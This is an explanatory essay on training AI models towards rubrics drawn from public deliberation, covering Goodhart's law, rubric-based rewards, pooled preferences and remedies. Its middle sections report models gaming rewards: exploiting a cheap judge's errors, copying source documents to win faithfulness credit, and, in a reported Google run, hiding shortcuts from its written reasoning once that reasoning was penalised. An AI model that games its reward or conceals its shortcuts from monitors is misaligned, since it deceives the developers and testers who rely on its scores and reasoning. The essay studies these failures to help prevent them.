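The advantage determines how strongly an answer changes the model. It depends only on differences within the group of answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a criterion when every answer fails it. For example, if an assistant never directs people in crisis to help, giving crisis handling more weight has no effect until one of its answers happens to do so.

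In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. AI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using reference answers as a guide. On HealthBench, a test with doctors' criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, the best version scored up to 31 per cent higher than a model trained on an AI judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7 per cent higher. The same AI judge supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so part of the HealthBench gain, unlike the GPQA-Diamond gain, may come from answers that suit this judge.

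Criteria written for individual prompts worked better than a fixed list of general ones, such as "response is concise". This is a problem for an assembly, because its recommendations are mostly general. But people didn't have to write the detailed criteria. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, models scored 34.8 per cent after training on criteria written by people, 35.9 per cent with AI-written criteria based on reference answers, and 32.0 per cent with AI-written criteria without them. An assembly could probably let an AI model write the detailed criteria if someone supplied good sample answers.

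### From public objectives to rules

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) had already worked out a method in which the public first says what should happen and experts then decide which behaviour would bring it about. Someone who wants a person in crisis to survive may still prefer the wrong reply because they mistakenly expect it to help. Asking people only about the aim keeps that mistake out of the result.

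The project covered three kinds of mental-health questions: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. For each, about 300 Americans discussed the subject, and GPT-4 turned widely supported statements into draft objectives. Seven mental-health experts revised the drafts, and about 300 more people voted on them. Objectives were kept if they had more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the group that supported them least. The final sets had 96 to 98 per cent support overall and at least 92 per cent in every group. An earlier process, in which the public approved rules of behaviour directly, had reached 76 per cent support on mental health. People agree more easily on aims, partly because this leaves disputes about means to the experts.

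The experts wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question and predicted whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over all objectives. GPT-4o then graded answers on each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it:

reward = sum of (grade × weight) / sum of weights

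The reward correlated at 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well 65 answers served the objectives. The agreement is close, but the sample is small, and nobody had yet trained a model to raise the reward.

The weights also measure how many objectives a rule helps with, not how bad it is to break the rule. Suppose there are 18 objectives, and one is to prevent suicide. A rule that every expert expects to help with this objective and no other gets a weight of 1/18, or about 0.06, while the average rule in the project had a weight of 0.35. A model could break the suicide rule and make up for the lost score by following almost any other rule.

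Konya and colleagues proposed using the reward to train models, monitor them in use and check them before release. Later research has mostly developed the last step of the process, turning written criteria into a reward, using criteria from experts and AI models.

The Collective Intelligence Project planned to launch an Epistemic Evaluation Suite in 2026 to measure whether models are truthful, grounded and impartial, and whether they reason in good faith. Experts would define the technical constraints, and public deliberation would help settle what these contested qualities mean. Developers could compare models on continuously updated leaderboards and "directly optimize for epistemic quality during training". The organisation argues that developers don't optimise for these qualities because hardly anyone measures them.

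That is a good reason to build the tests, but a high score means little if the developer trained on them. If the suite is used for both training and scoring, it should have one set of tests for developers to train on and another for the leaderboard.

### Goodhart's law in the invented city

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. It applies to training because people write a score with certain kinds of answers in mind, and the score matches their judgement on those answers, but training pushes the system towards any answer that scores well.

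Suppose the maker of assistant C trains it on the assembly's average weights of 30 for accuracy, 20 for recourse and 50 for crisis handling.

| Assistant (invented) | Accuracy | Recourse | Crisis handling | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 85 | 70 | 98 | 88.5 |
| C before training | 90 | 85 | 80 | 84.0 |
| C after training | 98 | 100 | 80 | 89.4 |

C now beats B, although it still fails 20 in every 100 people in crisis, four times the assembly's limit. To gain the same 5.4 points from crisis handling alone, C would have had to score 90.8 on it. Adding a standard paragraph about the human reviewer is easier than recognising a person who only hints at a crisis, so training will tend to raise the recourse score first, even if the maker doesn't intend it.

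C did improve, because residents get more correct answers and always learn how to reach a reviewer. The score is wrong only as a summary of what the assembly wanted. In the experiments below, the models themselves often got worse too.

### Neglected criteria

Training neglects whatever the criteria leave out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge. They then asked three leading AI models to compare its answers with those of the original model. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they were not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

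The content of the rubrics is a likely reason. Criteria that reward an answer for including something had 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something had only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The imbalance in weight is understandable, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should include but not every way it could mislead.

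Assemblies often say what an AI system must never do, but editors who reword these bans as positive requirements add to the imbalance between the two. For example, "Never mislead residents about their right to appeal" might become "mentions the right to appeal", which a model can satisfy while giving the wrong deadline for an appeal.

### Cheap criteria and offsetting

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what happens when easy criteria can offset a hard one. It trained small models on medical rubrics and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on doctors' criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the usual weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.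 When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

A weighted sum can reward a reminder to drink water as much as a correct decision about emergency care, and the reminder is much easier to produce. The researchers found this weakness before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The city could easily run the same check on its own score by deleting the crisis advice from good answers.

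They then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training of the smaller medical model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that count only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
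| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers made almost no difference. Changing how the verdicts were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness or slightly more, but no version came close to the untrained model. A model trained to copy the sample answers released with the rubrics did much better, reaching 66.3 for appropriateness with about as much coverage as the best version in the table, but it lost 5 to 6 points on a medical exam and a science test. A developer who mainly wants to respect an assembly's criteria might do better to show the model good answers than to reward it for earning points.

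The damage also depends on the subject. On a common set of tests, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper does not explain the rise in writing.

### Learned errors and hidden shortcuts

A judge model's errors matter more in training than in a single test, because the model being trained can learn to cause them. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with a cheaper judge, GPT-4o-mini. Before training, this judge wrongly credited answers in about 10 per cent of its verdicts on medical criteria. Among only the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy according to this judge, the share that all three members of a stronger panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the better judge, this share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

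The most common error, about a third of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. If the city's criterion is "gives a crisis number and encourages the person to call", a model may learn to give the number and stop. Splitting the criterion in two prevents this error but lets an answer make up for missing one half by meeting the other, so an answer should get credit only if it meets both.

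Even a judge that always tells good answers from bad can change how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap between a judge's scores for met and unmet criteria can differ from one criterion to another. Suppose the city's judge gives 0.9 to good answers on recourse and 0.1 to bad ones, but 0.6 and 0.4 on crisis handling. Recourse has a weight of 20 and crisis handling a weight of 50, so turning a bad answer into a good one adds 20 × 0.8 = 16 points on recourse but only 50 × 0.2 = 10 on crisis handling.

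Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, found that a safeguard against gaming can encourage it. Nagori trained models to answer questions from supplied documents, rewarding them on easily computed measures of word use that stood in for a judge's criteria. Many learned to copy the documents, which a judge checking for faithfulness to the source would rate highly. A penalty on the format of the answers raised the copying rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned up the answers. On medical research questions, the trained models' accuracy averaged 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the original model.

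A penalty can also teach a model to hide what it does. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, outside its production models, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on Argon, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

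The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run without the reasoning in view, the model used such words about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

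Google cited the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies when an assembly asks for an assistant to be open about how it reaches its answers. Testers can check this by reading its reasoning, but if a developer rewards reasoning that looks honest, testers may lose their best evidence.

### What pooled preferences lose

Developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from everyone's choices as if one typical person had made them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average welfare this can lose when people want different things.

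They assume that each person values every possible answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and that choices are partly random:

probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of X − value of Y)))

The number β measures how closely choices follow values. If β is 5, someone who values X at 1 and Y at 0 chooses X more than 99 per cent of the time, and someone who values X only 0.2 higher chooses it 73 per cent of the time. The shortfall, called distortion, is the worst case over all possible populations of this ratio:

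distortion = highest achievable average value / average value the trained model achieves

A distortion of 1 is perfect. The bounds below assume unlimited comparisons and are approximate for large β. The last column applies when the developer keeps the model close to its starting version, as developers usually do.

| Method | Model free to change | Model kept close to its starting version |
| --- | --- | --- |
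| RLHF | At least β, and at most in proportion to β² | At least exponential in β, or unlimited if the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head choices. Its guarantee is the best possible, but it cannot recover information missing from the comparisons.

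An invented example shows how comparisons can hide the strength of people's preferences. Ninety-five residents slightly prefer brisk replies, which they value at 0.022, to careful ones, which they value at 0. Five residents in crisis value careful replies at 1 and brisk ones at 0. With β at 5, brisk replies win 50.1 per cent of the comparisons. Yet careful replies have an average value of 0.05, which is 2.4 times the average of 0.021 for brisk ones. The residents in crisis can't choose the careful reply more than 100 per cent of the time, so their urgent need counts for barely more than a moderate preference would.

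These are worst cases, and real populations may lose much less. The result also assumes that values can be compared between people and that a higher average is the goal. An assembly can avoid the loss because its members can say how much something matters, and can set a floor to protect the five. But if a developer only asks the members to choose between pairs of answers and pools their choices, the developer loses the information about how much each thing matters to them.

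### Remedies in training

Rewards can include minimum requirements. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets a reward of zero. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, is less strict. An agent that breaks a non-negotiable criterion gets a penalty score for that criterion's group, but good results in other groups can offset the penalty.

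Both rules apply to single answers, while the assembly's limit applies to a rate. A zero reward stops a bad reply to a person in crisis from earning points for a correct address. It doesn't stop training from raising the average reward through better answers to everyone else. To enforce the limit, the developer can let the weight of crisis handling vary:

quantity to maximise = 30 × accuracy + 20 × recourse + λ × crisis handling

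After each check, the developer raises λ if crisis handling is below 95 per cent and lowers λ if it is above. The floor then determines the trade-off rate, so the assembly doesn't have to guess one. The developer should aim well above 95 per cent, because this method tends to settle near the limit and any test has a margin of error.

Strict rules can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, because if all its answers to a prompt get zero, the scores don't show which are better. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treated a whole rubric as one all-or-nothing requirement, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of answers. A developer may therefore have to start with partial credit or good examples.

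Another remedy is to keep the rewards for different criteria separate for longer. GDPO, a variant of the usual algorithm, normalises each reward within its group of answers before combining them, so a criterion with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the rest. Like z-scores, this makes the trade-off rate between criteria depend on which answers are in the group. It also doesn't prevent gaming, since Nagori used both algorithms and still got models that gamed the judges.

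Separate rewards let developers use the best check for each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that in one project, combining exact checks with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. The city could check the reviewer's address exactly and leave tone to a judge model. Some criteria should also count only if others are met first. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a plain sum ignores these dependencies. An assistant could then earn points for encouraging someone to call an incorrect phone number.

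Held-out criteria help reveal gaming. The doctors' criteria could reveal that the medical model had got worse only because the model had never trained on them. The city shouldn't hold back a whole subject, because training would then neglect it. It should use different crisis conversations and wordings for training and testing, and have assembly members read some answers without a checklist.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead remove a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion is a steady target. They graded their largest model's answers to science questions with a stronger judge than the one used in training. Over the last third of training, the model's score averaged 57.4 per cent when about half the criteria were removed and 50.4 per cent when all were kept. But with all criteria kept, the score had peaked at 67.5 per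 cent about a third of the way through training, so stopping then would have helped more than removing criteria.

The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop training. In the medical run, it rose to 72 per cent while the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 31.2. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so Yang and colleagues used it only every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the model itself. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the true best point in all four main runs. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which usually only the developer has.

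In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can tell when a model starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins.

When the public is divided, a developer can train several models. The larger camp in the invented assembly gave crisis handling 80 of 100 points, and the smaller camp gave it 5. The trained C scores 97.8 and B scores 80.4 with the smaller camp's weights, while C scores 83.8 and B scores 93.9 with the larger camp's. Offering both kinds of assistant would satisfy more members than a compromise. Separate versions suit choices that affect only the user, such as the length of replies. But a person in crisis might be using the version that gives crisis handling 5 points, so every version has to meet the same floors.

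Further deliberation can correct the criteria behind the score. The Collective Intelligence Project describes its work as a loop from public input to shared norms, tests, model behaviour and then new input. After a training run, the city could show members conversations from before and after, ask what had got worse, and add the missing criteria for the next version. But deliberation is too slow to supervise a training run in progress. In one set of medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. The developer therefore also needs automatic checks during training.

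### Public and private targets

Every developer trains its models towards some target, so a developer that rejects an imperfect public target will usually use a private one. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that without other approaches, "private defaults become global rules". A few companies then decide for everyone how an assistant should weigh a correct answer against a person's safety, and most users never learn what they decided.

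Reward gaming can affect a company's private rubric as well as one based on public criteria, and experts or AI models wrote the rubrics in the experiments above. Outsiders can at least examine a public rubric. Anyone with the rubrics could check the calculation that 90 per cent of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, whereas the public knows about Google's hidden shortcuts only because Google chose to report them.

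A private target also has advantages. A company can correct its own target in a day, while a city may have to reconvene its assembly to correct a public one. Published criteria are easier to train on. A public score can also protect a bad product from criticism, since C's maker could answer complaints by saying that C scores highest on what citizens asked for. Developers usually combine many sources of feedback, and replacing them all with one public score would probably make their models worse.

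That last objection doesn't apply if the public's criteria replace only the company's own list of principles. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, this made the model less biased and about equally capable, though the developer still had to reduce the weight of the harmlessness data. The public's choice of criteria, floors and trade-offs can guide training alongside other things the model learns from. The developer is still responsible for noticing when answers get worse as the score rises, and the city is still responsible for running its own tests on the resulting model.
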